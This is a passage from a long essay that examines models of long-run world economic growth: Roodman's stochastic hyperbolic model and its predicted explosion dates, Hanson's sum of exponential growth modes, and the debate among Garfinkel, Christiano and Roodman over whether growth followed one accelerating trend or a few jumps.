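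A quick calculation suggests that the equation greatly overstates the volatility of the modern world economy. With his fitted constants, a typical yearly shock is about 0.5% of output in 10,000 BCE and about 10% in 2019. But in his own data, yearly growth has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% since 1950. This matters for judging recent history because, with shocks that large, even a decade of growth well below the trend can be put down to chance.

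Sornette and Andersen, by contrast, in *A Nonlinear Super-Exponential Rational Model of Speculative Financial Bubbles*, give the shocks the same power of the price as the growth term, so growth that is a hundred times as fast comes with shocks a hundred times as large. Shocks that scale this way may suit a stock market bubble, but for world output they would make the mismatch with the calm modern data even worse. Their equation also has an exact solution, in which the price is a power of 1/D. D follows a random walk with a steady downward drift, and the price becomes infinite when D reaches zero.

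Unlike Roodman's model, theirs also makes the chance of a crash rise with the expected return, as investors would demand, so a crash always comes before the price reaches infinity. A similar term in a growth model would represent a collapse that becomes more likely as growth speeds up.

Departures from the trend can be deterministic. *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture*, by Ide and Sornette, describes a model in which a restoring force competes with accelerating growth, producing swings that become more frequent as the singularity approaches. Roodman's method would treat these swings as a series of random shocks.

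The model's most obvious limitation is that a single variable, output, has to represent population, capital and technology. The Malthusian account of early growth needs at least two variables, because population has to respond to income. An equation with only one may therefore not easily produce both the long period of almost no growth and the later take-off.

### The many-factor model behind it

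Roodman defends the one-variable equation as an approximation to a richer model, which has no random shocks. In his main example, output depends on technology (A), capital (K), population (P) and human capital (H), meaning skills and education:

Y = A × K^0.3 × P^0.3 × H^0.3

Natural resources have the remaining exponent of 0.1, but they are fixed, so they drop out. People reinvest part of their output in each of the four inputs, and each input also wears out:

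yearly change in an input = share reinvested × A^φ × Y − yearly loss

The exponent φ (phi) determines how existing technology affects the investment. When the investment is in technology itself, φ works as it does in Kremer's general model, except that research uses output instead of people.

| Input | Share of output reinvested | Yearly loss | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 2.5% | 0.1% | −0.5 |
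| Capital | 25% | 3% | 0 |
| Population | 20% | 2% | −0.1 |
| Human capital | 4% | 2% | 0.1 |

The reinvestment shares roughly follow modern world spending on research, capital, health and food, and education. The negative φ for population means that parents have fewer children as technology advances, and the positive φ for human capital means that they invest more in each child.

Roodman explains the tendency to accelerate with a simpler example. An economy starts with one unit of every input and one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, each input now gains four units instead of one, rising from 2 to 6. Output therefore grows ninefold in the second generation, to 36, compared with fourfold in the first, so growth is speeding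 up.

The full model can't settle into steady growth. If every input grew at a constant rate, output would have to grow 1.5 times as fast as technology, because φ is −0.5 and technology could not otherwise keep growing at a constant rate. Capital would grow as fast as output, population slightly slower and human capital slightly faster, and the last two differences would cancel out. In the production equation, output growth would then equal technology growth plus 0.9 times output growth, so output would have to grow ten times as fast as technology. Both conditions can hold only if neither output nor technology grows at all.

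Steady growth would require a φ of exactly −9 for technology. Above −9, reinvestment more than makes up for the growing difficulty of research, so a growing economy accelerates. Roodman reworked the estimate by Bloom and colleagues to measure research in money and got a φ of about −3, well above −9.

Zero growth is possible in this model, but it is unstable. Roodman ran two simulations with the same starting population, setting the other three inputs to 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other. The first economy stayed nearly still for centuries and then grew explosively around 1800, while the second decayed. The 0.3% difference in inputs determined the outcome, which he knew no way to predict without running the simulation. This is part of his case for a random model, which can imitate this unpredictability with much simpler mathematics. Johansen and Sornette also found that population, capital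 and technology can accelerate together even if none of them would do so alone.

Economists usually get steady growth by assuming that some inputs grow at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model, as Robert Solow did for technology and labour in the 1950s. If both grow by 1% a year regardless of output, output growth in the equations above settles at about 3.3% a year. Faster growth cannot last, because capital and skills alone have diminishing returns. Roodman argues that Solow assumed the steady growth his model was supposed to explain.

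That is a fair criticism of steady growth as a theory of the very long run, when output surely affected both population and technology. But the explosive result also depends on the assumption that extra output keeps producing extra people. If population stays constant, the dividing line for φ moves, by the same algebra, from −9 to about −1.6. The estimate of −3 is then below that line, so growth slows instead of exploding.

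When the many-factor model does explode, all the growing inputs head for infinity at the same moment, and each comes to follow its own hyperbolic equation. The same is true of output. In a simple version without diminishing returns to the ordinary inputs, Roodman shows that

φ ≈ 2B − 1/(2B)

where φ is the exponent for technology. A B of 0.5, the value behind Korotayev and Malkov's squared hyperbola, corresponds to a φ of zero. The formula holds only close to the explosion, though, and more than half of the observations in Roodman's preferred series come from before 1500.

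## What does the stochastic model find in the historical record?

Roodman fitted his equation to four versions of the GWP series. Under each fit, output is practically certain to explode, meaning reach infinity. He mildly prefers the version that starts in 10,000 BCE and has one observation per decade after 1950. That version gives a B of 0.55 and a median explosion year of 2047.

| Series starts | Data after 1950 | Observations | B (standard error) | Median explosion year (standard error) | Chance of no explosion after 2019 |
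|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | yearly | 100 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9 years) | 5 × 10⁻¹³⁹ |
| 1,000,000 BCE | ten-yearly | 38 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7 years) | 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 10,000 BCE | yearly | 97 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14 years) | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵⁴ |
| 10,000 BCE | ten-yearly | 35 | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8 years) | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |

Switching from ten-yearly to yearly data delays the predicted explosion by 19 years in the longer series and 26 years in the shorter one. Roodman expected a shift in this direction, because short-term recoveries and setbacks in yearly data can hide the long-term tendency to accelerate. If the model were right, though, the extra observations would not distort the estimate, since the model allows for the time between them. In the shorter series, 69 of the 97 yearly observations are from after 1950, when growth accelerated much less than the model predicts. These observations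 may delay the predicted date by giving that period more influence.

Roodman gives a 95% range of 16 years either side of 2047 for the preferred fit. This range covers uncertainty about the constants but not about whether the equation is right. Chance adds further spread. The waiting-time formula in the previous section implies that about 90% of histories that start from 2019 output and follow the best-fit constants explode between 2039 and 2059.

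The data end in 2019, before the pandemic recession. The preferred constants imply growth of about 7% in 2019, but output grew 2.9%. On the fitted curve, without further shocks, output in 2026 would be about 80% higher than in 2019. At the actual 2019 growth rate, output would rise only 22% over those seven years.

All four fits overwhelmingly reject exponential growth. However, exponential growth here means a constant tendency to grow over the whole series, which hardly anyone believes in. A few sudden jumps in the growth rate would also produce this rejection, so it is weak evidence for a smoothly accelerating trend.

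Roodman also converts B into φ, the exponent for technology, using the formula that holds only near an explosion. The preferred fit gives a φ of 0.20 (standard error 0.18), so each unit of research spending has added roughly the same absolute amount to technology over the very long run. His φ for the modern United States was about −3, so he concludes that ideas may have become harder to find in recent decades even if there is no clear trend over the longer history.

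### Why the chance of no explosion is so small

In the waiting-time formula, X₀ / (a × G), the random number G is always positive, so an explosion is certain if there is no depreciation. With depreciation, output can also decay forever, which happens if G is below bX₀/a. In the preferred fit this threshold is about 0.012, while G averages about 24. The chance that G is so far below its average is roughly

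0.0121^23.8 / Γ(24.8) ≈ (2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁶) / (3.1 × 10²³) ≈ 10⁻⁶⁹

where Γ, the gamma function, extends factorials to numbers that are not whole.

If output never explodes in the model, it must decay towards zero. To do so, it must fall below the level at which depreciation balances reinvestment, which is $69 million a year in the preferred fit. That is about a millionth of 2019 output, or enough to support some 170,000 people at subsistence. Such a collapse would take an extraordinary run of bad shocks, because reinvestment keeps pushing output back up.

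The exact exponent means very little because the standard error of the probability is almost fifty times the probability. The probability depends on the depreciation rate, which is estimated at 0.003% a year with a standard error of 0.013%, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Raising depreciation by one standard error, with the other constants fixed, makes an escape about 10¹⁶ times as likely. If depreciation were zero, the chance of escape would be exactly zero.

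More importantly, the calculation assumes that the equation holds forever, so it gives no probability to falling birth rates, resource limits or anything else changing how growth depends on output. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the equation stops applying would matter far more than 10⁻⁶⁹. And since output cannot become infinite, the real chance of no explosion in the model's sense is 100%.

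### A takeoff that the model makes unlikely

For the start of the longest series, by contrast, the same formula gives a 98% chance that the economy never takes off. Deevey's population figure for 1,000,000 BCE implies output of $50 million a year. In the fit with yearly data, reinvestment balances depreciation at $77 million, so the economy starts below that threshold and will probably shrink. When Roodman simulated 99 histories from this starting point, one exploded within a quarter of a million years and the others decayed.

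He offers two explanations for the conflict between the model and what happened. The first is that the model is roughly right and humanity was lucky. Only a history with a takeoff would contain anyone writing papers about economic growth, so by the anthropic principle we should not be surprised to find ourselves in one, however rare such histories are. The second is that the model is seriously incomplete. It has no Malthusian mechanism to hold income near subsistence while population adjusts, which makes it too unstable. It also uses the same constants before and after the evolution of language.

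The second explanation is much better, because luck of this kind can explain why a takeoff happened but not why it took so long. By the same formula, even among the 2% of histories that do take off, half explode within about 160,000 years. The chance of waiting a million years, as humanity did, is far below one in a million. An economy governed by this equation soon moves away from the threshold in one direction or the other, so it can't stay nearly still for that long.

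The 98% figure also depends heavily on the data. It falls to 61%, with a standard error of 51 percentage points, if the data after 1950 are taken every ten years instead of every year. If Deevey had guessed 250,000 people instead of 125,000, and the constants of the yearly fit stayed the same, the figure would be about 26%.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, thinks this failure is only a weak reason to distrust the model's forecasts, because ideas could not spread easily before language and people could not accumulate much capital until they settled down. This is a sensible reason to start the series in 10,000 BCE. But it also implies that the constants can change when people start living differently, and the forecast of 2047 assumes that they will not change again.

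The preferred series avoids the problem of the missing takeoff. Starting from 10,000 BCE, the median simulated history explodes in 1527, with a standard error of more than 3,000 years, and actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. This looks impressive, but Roodman chose the constants to fit that same series. The simulated histories also differ by thousands of years in when they take off, so staying near the middle is not a demanding test. (His paper puts the chance of no explosion from this starting point at about 1 in 6 billion, while his blog post says 1 in 100 million.)

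### Population, income per person and France

Roodman acknowledges that the equation is less suitable for other series, but he tried it on three of them. All the fits below start in 10,000 BCE and use data at ten-year intervals after 1950.

| Series | B (standard error) | Median explosion year from 2019 (standard error) | Median explosion year from 10,000 BCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8 years) | 1527 CE |
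| World population | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 (48 years) | 1831 CE |
| GWP per person | 1.70 (0.34) | 2028 (5 years) | 6822 BCE |
| Income per person in France | 0.95 (0.26) | 2065 (43 years) | 6674 BCE |

B is almost the same for population as for GWP, which makes sense because population growth accounts for most GWP growth before modern times. The population estimate is about half Kremer's 1.03. The projected explosion comes more than a century later than for GWP, presumably because of the worldwide fall in birth rates. The equation can represent this fall only as bad luck, so the fit is a compromise. The fitted constants imply population growth of about 0.7% a year in 1960, when the actual rate was 1.9%, and 1.2% in 2019, when it was 1.1%. The projected explosion date of 2175 therefore reflects much of the slowdown that von Foerster's curve missed.

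The fits for income per person are much worse. Income hardly changed for thousands of years and then rose steeply within a few centuries. The equation can produce such a sharp turn only with a high B, but most simulated histories with these constants turn upwards far too early. Half of those that start in 10,000 BCE explode by about 6700 BCE.

The equation is also unsuited in principle to income per person, because it assumes that a quantity grows through reinvestment in itself. Societies can reinvest output, but income per person is a ratio that depends on how output and population grow together, which an equation with one variable cannot describe.

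Roodman used France to represent the frontier (the richest and most productive economies) because it was near the frontier in both Roman and modern times and has good records since 1280. But the French series has only 21 observations after the first, and he copied its two earliest figures from the world average. French growth also depends heavily on ideas from other countries. The evidence against exponential growth is weaker for France than for the other series (p = 0.016, compared with less than 0.001). Davidson points out that every French observation after 1870 was below the model's median prediction, mostly between the 20th and 35th percentiles of its predictions.

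The fitted dates are also inconsistent with each other. Output is population times income per person, so if income per person became infinite in 2028, output would too, 19 years before the date in the GWP fit. The 2028 date already looks very unlikely, because on a smooth curve with a B of 1.7 that reaches infinity in 2028, income per person would be growing almost 30% a year in 2026.

### How sensitive is the date to the data?

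To see whether errors in the ancient figures could distort the forecast, Roodman scaled the whole GWP series down and then up, using HYDE's error ranges. The oldest figures changed by a factor of 2.7, those for 1 CE by a factor of 2.1, and the most recent by 1%. Scaling down lowered B to 0.49 and moved the median explosion year to 2050. Scaling up raised B to 0.62 and moved the median to 2043.

This result is reassuring about one kind of error, in which the old estimates are all too high or all too low, but it doesn't cover independent errors. Although growth still accelerated between 10,000 BCE and 1500 when he scaled all the figures up, raising only the figure for 1 CE by the same factor of 2.1 would turn the acceleration into a slowdown, as it does for population.

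Independent errors might leave the predicted date nearly unchanged, because ancient growth was far slower than today's by any plausible estimate. Davidson rightly notes that errors in the ancient data barely affect the model's forecast but weaken the evidence that the model describes the past correctly. A forecast can be stable simply because the equation forces a power law through slow growth long ago and fast growth now.

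Davidson also refitted the model to shorter series, beginning in 2000 BCE, 1 CE, 1000, 1300, 1600 and 1800. Every fit predicted that growth would eventually reach 30% a year, but the later the series began, the later the median date. The chance of reaching that rate by 2100 exceeded 50% only for series that began in 1300 or earlier. With fewer old observations, the slow acceleration since 1950 has more influence. The forecast for this century therefore depends on including the older figures, but hardly on their exact values.

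The choice of income estimates matters somewhat more. DeLong's series ends in 2000, so Roodman ended his own there for a fair comparison. His series then gave a B of 0.60 and a median explosion year of 2031, while DeLong's gave 0.52 and 2022.

The explosion date is also sensitive to recent data. With the preferred series, the median date is 2031 using data to 2000 and 2047 using data to 2019. Adding the observations for 2010 and 2019 moved the date by 16 years, far more than rescaling the ancient figures did. The median explosion was 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019. Davidson says the date moves by less than five years in all of these checks, but that is true only of the rescaling.

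### Where the predictions missed

A stochastic model predicts a range for each observation, so its errors are easy to check. Roodman calculated where each actual GWP value fell within the range the model predicted from the previous value. An observation at the 90th percentile, for example, is higher than 90% of the model's predicted outcomes. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each should be independent of the one before it.

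The preferred fit passes a test for even spread (the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, p = 0.49) but fails the test for independence (p = 0.007). Both fits to yearly data fail both tests. He notes that the fits to ten-yearly data may pass the first test only because they have too few observations to reveal a problem.

Roodman calculated these percentiles from a model fitted to the whole series, including the values it was supposed to predict. He therefore repeated the exercise, fitting the model only to the data before each observation. The earliest fits often failed for lack of observations, so the results are usable only from about 1500. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the distribution predicted from data up to 1700. The observations for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the fits for those years included the previous period of fast growth. Roodman takes these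 three underpredictions as strong evidence that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

Since 1960 the errors have been in the opposite direction. In the fit to the whole series, the percentiles fall with every observation from 1960 to 2019. In the version that uses only earlier data, Roodman describes all the observations since 1960 as low. Davidson puts 1980 between the 40th and 50th percentiles, close to the median, and 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 between the 20th and 30th.

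Each of these misses is mild on its own, mainly because the model's shocks are much larger than those the world economy has had since 1950. Starting from actual output in 2010, the preferred constants imply that GWP would grow by about 90% by 2019, but it grew by 37%.

The run of low values is stronger evidence against the model than any single low value, because the model treats shocks as independent: bad luck in one decade doesn't make bad luck in the next more likely. The last four observations all fall below the 30th percentile. If they had been chosen in advance, the chance of this would be 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. They were not, so it is fairer to use the chance of such a run anywhere among the 14 observations from 1600 to 2019, which is about 6%. The record also contains three consecutive observations above the 90th percentile, and the chance of a run like that is about 1%. Either run could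 have occurred by chance, but together they suggest that something persistent was affecting growth in each period.

The model forecasts growth from the current level of output alone, so after a decade of slow growth it predicts a return to the full speed implied by its equation. If the cause of the slow growth persists, the next prediction will also be too high, and the predicted explosion too early. Davidson notes that the recent figures would be less surprising if the model allowed shocks in neighbouring periods to be correlated. Such a model, however, would also predict that slow growth tends to continue.

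The equation's errors suggest that the growth rate rose more abruptly during industrialisation than a power law with this exponent allows, and then stopped rising. For 1870 to 1913, the preferred constants imply average growth of about 0.8% a year, while actual growth was 2.1%. For 2010 to 2019, they imply 7.1%, while actual growth was 3.5%.

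## Was there one accelerating trend or a few jumps?

Roodman's equation underpredicted growth in the nineteenth century and has overpredicted it since about 1960. We would see the same pattern if growth had jumped during industrialisation and then settled at a new rate. Many historians describe the past in roughly this way, with very slow growth among hunter-gatherers, faster growth among farmers, much faster growth in industrial societies, and fairly short transitions between eras.

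### Hanson's sum of exponentials

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, turned this description into an equation. (He revised the paper in 2000, the date most people cite.) World output is a sum of terms, each of which grows exponentially at its own constant rate:

Y = c₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + c₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + c₃ × 2^(t/D₃) + c₄ × 2^(t/D₄)

Each term is a "growth mode", such as farming. D is its doubling time, and c sets its size at a reference date. The growth rate of the total is the average of the modes' growth rates, weighted by their shares of output. A fast mode that starts tiny hardly affects the total at first, but its share rises every year until it dominates. Total growth therefore speeds up even though each mode grows at a constant rate.

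Hanson fitted the equation to 54 estimates of world output since 2,000,000 BCE, mostly from DeLong's series. He replaced Deevey's population guesses with a genetic estimate of 10,000 people in 2,000,000 BCE and a figure of half a million around 750,000 BCE. The half-million figure is the 1984 estimate that seems to contain an arithmetic error. The table shows his results and those of a second version, explained below.

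| Mode | Doubling time in the sum | Largest term from | Doubling time in the second version | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson had no good interpretation for the mode with a 58-year doubling time, but with only three terms the fit was visibly much worse. A mode that grows much faster than the one before it takes only about 6.3 of its own doublings to go from 10% of output to 90%. For a mode that doubles every 15 years, that is about 95 years. The real acceleration took several centuries, so the sum needs the 58-year mode as well.

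He therefore preferred a second version, which combines two modes x and y using a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is the plain sum. A larger a makes the switch to the faster mode sharper, and an a close to 0 makes it very gradual. The fitted value of a was 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. Hanson attributes the difference to farming having competed with hunting for land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other.

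This version omits the unnamed mode, but it implies that the Industrial Revolution is only half over. In the formula, the industrial mode's weight in total growth rises from 10% to 90% between about 1800 and 2230. Growth should have been about 5.5% a year in 2020 and should keep rising towards 11%, even if no new mode appears.

Hanson reports average errors of 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the CES version, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. These percentages look too small to be errors in the level of output. For example, the usual estimates show world output hardly growing between 200 and 500 CE, while the farming mode would have grown by 27%. The percentages may instead be errors in the logarithm of output, but the ranking of the models probably holds either way.

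A harder test is to predict data that were not used to fit the model. When Hanson used only data up to 1900, the sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, while the CES version predicted only 22-fold growth. In his series, output grew 37-fold. The sum's prediction is impressive, although he seems to have settled on four terms after looking at the whole series.

The years since 2000 provide another test. Hanson's constants imply average growth of about 4.5% a year from 2000 to 2019 for the sum and 5.2% for the CES version. Output grew about 3.6% a year, but his series includes DeLong's adjustment for better and more varied goods, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year. The fair comparison is therefore with 4.3%, which is close to the sum's 4.5%. Roodman's model, fitted to data up to 2000, had a median explosion year of 2031. A smooth curve to that date implies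 that output would grow almost fivefold by 2019, but it only doubled.

The sum is less convincing as a theory. Roodman points out that, taken literally, it implies that the dynamics behind every later revolution were already present in our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. Industry would have doubled 127 times between 1 CE and 1903, so its output in 1 CE would have been about 10³⁸ times smaller than in 1903, far less than one person's output. Hanson suggests a more sensible reading, in which a new mode cannot begin until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology.

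Hanson also looked for something that was already growing at the industrial era's rate before industry dominated the economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. This might mean that organised science is the real source of modern growth, but Hanson calls the evidence weak. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of US engineers every 10, so with enough measures to choose from, one was likely to match.

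### Would another jump follow?

Hanson's model is built from periods of steady growth, but its forecast is even more dramatic than Roodman's. In the CES version, each new mode doubled output roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before. The mode before hunting is the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years. If the next jump is as large as one of those three, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The jumps in the four-term sum are less regular and give doubling times between about 0.05 and 4 years.

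To date the next jump, Hanson assumed that the industrial mode would last about as long as earlier ones, measured by how much output grew. The resulting dates range from 1963 to 2162, depending on the version and the exact measure, and several have already passed. In the abstract of the final version of his paper, Hanson writes more cautiously that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

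Three jumps are a tiny sample, and one of them concerns brains rather than economies. But the forecast shows how close a series of jumps can be to a single accelerating trend. In the CES version, the doubling time halved 15.1 times from hunting to industry, while output doubled 16.5 times. Dividing the first number by the second gives a scale exponent of about 0.92. If later jumps followed the same pattern, each era would be far shorter than the last, and infinitely many would fit into a finite time, so growth would follow a hyperbola in steps. Hanson doesn't expect an infinite series, but he notes that even a mode with a "slow" doubling time of two years would last only forty years if it ran for twenty doublings.

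The Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth* defends the view that this century could be exceptionally important. It argues that even if better data ruled out steady acceleration, a sudden speed-up would still be plausible because growth has jumped before. It concedes that there is no strong reason for the jumps to follow a pattern.

The estimated chance of another jump depends on whether we measure time in years or in doublings of output. There were two jumps in the roughly 12,000 years from 10,000 BCE to 2019. At that rate, the chance of another in the next century is under 2%. But output doubled about 15.5 times in that period, or about eight doublings per jump. A century of growth at 3.5% a year contains five doublings, which puts the chance near 50%. Christiano favours counting in doublings, and Hanson's suggestion that a larger economy has more chances to discover a new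 mode would support him. Years might be the better measure if the jumps depended on climate or political accidents, but two jumps are too few to tell which measure is right.

### The argument between Garfinkel, Christiano and Roodman

In a 2020 post that is more about the past than the future, Garfinkel argues that the rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution may have been a one-off transition, and that there is almost no evidence it continued an older trend. He considers Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative to a single accelerating trend, but not the most likely. He suspects that growth within each earlier era was irregular, with a rough upper limit on its rate.

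Christiano replied that a model with three exponentials has many more constants than a hyperbola, so it should fit much better even if it is wrong. He is right that extra constants need a penalty. Under a common one, the Bayesian information criterion, each extra constant has to make the data about √n times as probable, where n is the number of observations. That factor is about 7 for Hanson's 54 points. Hanson's sum of three exponentials has eight constants and a general hyperbola has three, so the sum has to make the data about 21,000 times as probable as the hyperbola does.

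On Hanson's figures, it passes easily. If the typical error is 10% for the hyperbola and 1.8% for the sum, and the errors are independent, the sum makes the data about 10⁴⁰ times as probable. But the errors are clearly not independent, because he found waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years, and this greatly reduces the sum's advantage. His hyperbola also had a fixed singularity date, whereas in Roodman's model every shock moves the date. So the result counts against a smooth hyperbola, but not necessarily against one with random shocks.

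The objection is even weaker against Garfinkel's own claim. A model with one jump since 10,000 BCE needs four constants: the growth rate before the jump, the growth rate after it, the date of the jump, and the size of the shocks. Roodman's equation also has four.

Christiano also argues that three exponentials fit the data after 1500 terribly. His criticism holds for a model with a sudden jump in 1800. In Roodman's series, output grew about 0.08% a year from AD 1 to 1500, 0.24% from 1500 to 1700, 2.1% from 1870 to 1913 and 3.8% from 1950 to 2019. The growth rate had therefore tripled before there were any steam-powered factories. Hanson's models fit better, but only because of the unnamed mode or the very gradual transition. Garfinkel replies that nobody should expect a transition to look like the sum of two exponentials, especially one that spread unevenly around the world. He also thinks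 that American crops such as maize and potatoes caused much of the early surge, which would make it partly an ecological accident. His explanation is plausible, but it is hard to test if the transition can have any shape.

Christiano also argues that Garfinkel is inconsistent in rejecting guesswork while taking separate eras seriously. According to Christiano, we take those eras seriously mainly because people have long talked about agricultural and industrial revolutions, and that tradition rests on the same kind of guesswork. I'd give the tradition less weight if it rested only on estimates of world population and output, but it doesn't.

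Historians of the period also use wages, prices, coal output and records of inventions. The objection therefore weakens precise claims about how much world growth jumped more than it weakens the claim that its causes changed.

Roodman mostly agreed with Christiano. His complaint that Garfinkel tests B = 1 when the question is whether B is above 0 is fair for parts of the post, and Garfinkel accepted it. But it doesn't undermine the regressions, which let B vary and still showed no clear sign of a positive value before about 1750. Garfinkel said he would count accurate data up to 1700 as consistent with the hyperbolic view if the estimate of B was not significantly below 0.5. The upper end of his own interval, which runs from about −0.2 to 0.5, is right at that threshold.

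Roodman also objects that comparisons mean little without a stated error model, because any curve fits any data if the errors can take any form. If the errors are supposed to be independent, however, a wrong curve can be recognized because it will be too high for several observations in a row and then too low. Garfinkel accepted this too. But Roodman's preferred fit fails the same test, and Hanson's long waves suggest that his fit would also fail.

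Roodman is open to the idea that growth is episodic, partly because the 1820 observation was unlikely under his model, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that the episodes are all in the past. But he lacks a simple theory that explains the episodes, in which the state of the economy determines when the next one comes.

### What is left without the data before 1500?

Christiano thinks dropping the unreliable figure for 1 CE removes one piece of evidence for steady acceleration but doesn't weaken the rest. Garfinkel thinks the remaining data can't show whether growth accelerated steadily or in a few jumps.

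Growth rates averaged over whole eras, which don't depend on the figure for 1 CE, roughly fit either one accelerating trend or a few jumps. Population grew about 0.00035% a year from 1,000,000 to 10,000 BCE on Deevey's guess, 0.041% from then until 1500, and 0.39% from 1500 to 1950. Comparing these rates with typical population levels gives a B (the exponent relating growth rate to population) of about 1.2 between the first and second eras and 0.7 between the second and third. One rough power law passes fairly near all three averages, while a separate constant rate for each era matches them by construction.

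If we use only the years since 1500, output grew about 16 times as fast in 1950–2019 as in 1500–1700, which implies a B of about 0.67. A single transition could produce the same rise, but the growth rate would then level off, whereas on a hyperbola it would keep rising. Without the ancient figures, the decades since 1950 are therefore the most informative part of the record, and they favour a transition unless something else explains the slowdown.

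### Economic accounts of a single transition

Garfinkel is sympathetic to the idea of a transition mostly because of economic history. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, while China, with around 30 times as many people, made little technological progress in the same period. Growth also varies enormously between modern countries for reasons unrelated to population. South Korea's economy may have grown ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, so bad institutions can evidently hold growth back for decades. Before the nineteenth century, most countries also got nearly all their energy from plants, animals, wind and water, although England was already burning coal instead of wood.

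Christiano replies that a long list of causes makes a jump less likely, unless they all changed together. Garfinkel thinks they did, and that some caused others. He cites the historian Robert Allen, who argues that expanding trade raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing in a country with cheap coal. Christiano also thinks China might have industrialised within a few centuries anyway, a delay well within the noise of Roodman's model. This is a reasonable defence of a model of world totals, which doesn't predict where growth will speed up, but it makes the model harder to test against what historians know.

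The best-known formal account is "unified growth theory," which the economists Oded Galor and David Weil published in 2000. Roodman calls it perhaps the most comprehensive of the models meant to reproduce the Industrial Revolution. In the model, parents choose how many children to have and how much to educate each one. Education is more valuable when technology is changing quickly, and technology improves faster when the population is larger or better educated.

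At first the population is small, and technology changes too slowly to make education worthwhile. Parents use extra income to have more children, as Malthus described. The larger population gradually speeds up invention until parents start to invest in schooling. Educated people then invent faster, which makes schooling more valuable, and growth accelerates. Later, parents have fewer children and educate them more, so population growth falls while income per person keeps rising.

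This theory includes both a trend and a transition. Before the takeoff, it relies on the same feedback between people and ideas as Kremer's model, so growth should already have been rising slowly. Other models don't require growth to accelerate before the takeoff. In one by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, people can produce goods with a method that needs land or one that doesn't. Both methods improve steadily, but nobody uses the second until it becomes profitable, and then growth rises. Better figures for the years before 1700 could in principle distinguish these theories. Neither predicts a further jump by itself.

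### Separate hyperbolas and other divisions

Ron Nielsen, whose reciprocal plots the first section described, rejects both Hanson's steady eras and the takeoff. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, fits three separate hyperbolas, all with B = 1:

| Period | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate at the end | Implied singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
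| 10,000–500 BCE | 0.010% | 0.252% | about 100 CE |
| 500–1200 CE | 0.066% | 0.123% | about 2013 |
| 1400–1950 | 0.157% | 1.142% | about 2037 |

Nielsen concludes that there was never any stagnation and that the Industrial Revolution did not boost world population. In *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research* (2017), he accuses Galor and many others of inventing mechanisms to explain an illusion. He argues that a hyperbola looks flat for a long time and then steep, so it makes no sense to divide it into stages with different causes.

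Nielsen is right that a smooth curve can look like a takeoff. But a smooth curve can have several causes, and Galor and Weil's theory would produce a fairly smooth one for population. World totals can also hide regional jumps. Nielsen fits Africa's population with a slow hyperbola until about 1870 and a fast one afterwards, and his constants imply that growth rose from about 0.16% to 0.76% a year where the two curves meet. He doesn't call this a takeoff, because growth before it was slow but not zero.

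His early hyperbola is also hard to reconcile with the usual explanation of hyperbolic growth. For the same number of people, growth after 500 CE was only about a sixth as fast as before 500 BCE, and Kremer's simple model cannot explain why. The description is also more complicated than Hanson's, with six constants for the curves and four dates for the breaks. Nielsen's *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) extends it to two million years and fits one hyperbola from 27,000 BCE to about 510 CE, with no break at the start of farming.

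In *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, Lehman, Loberg and colleagues (2021) divide the record at three great ecological discontinuities, which they attribute to cultural changes in human and prehuman societies. Within each period, the growth rate rises or falls linearly with population. According to Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska, the analysis used 36 parameter values for 98 data points, half of which are from after 1970.

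Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska's plot of growth against population has one straight stretch from about 700 CE to 1966. A year later, Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues used logarithmic axes and a slightly different data set, and found constant growth from 1100 to 1680 followed by a new regime. On ordinary axes, everything before 1680 falls in the bottom fifth of the population scale, so a period of constant growth there is easy to miss. Yakovenko also puts a change of regime near 1700. This agreement is more convincing than any of the earlier boundaries, which depend on smoothed guesses.

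### How would a proper comparison work?

A fair test would first express each view as a random process that assigns a probability to the observed figures. Roodman's equation already does this. In the simplest jump model, the logarithm of output drifts upwards at one rate before a certain date and at another rate after it, with random shocks throughout. The change in the logarithm between two observations then follows a normal distribution, with a mean equal to the growth rate times the number of years between them and a variance proportional to that number of years. A more realistic version would let the rate change gradually and make a bad decade more likely after another bad one.

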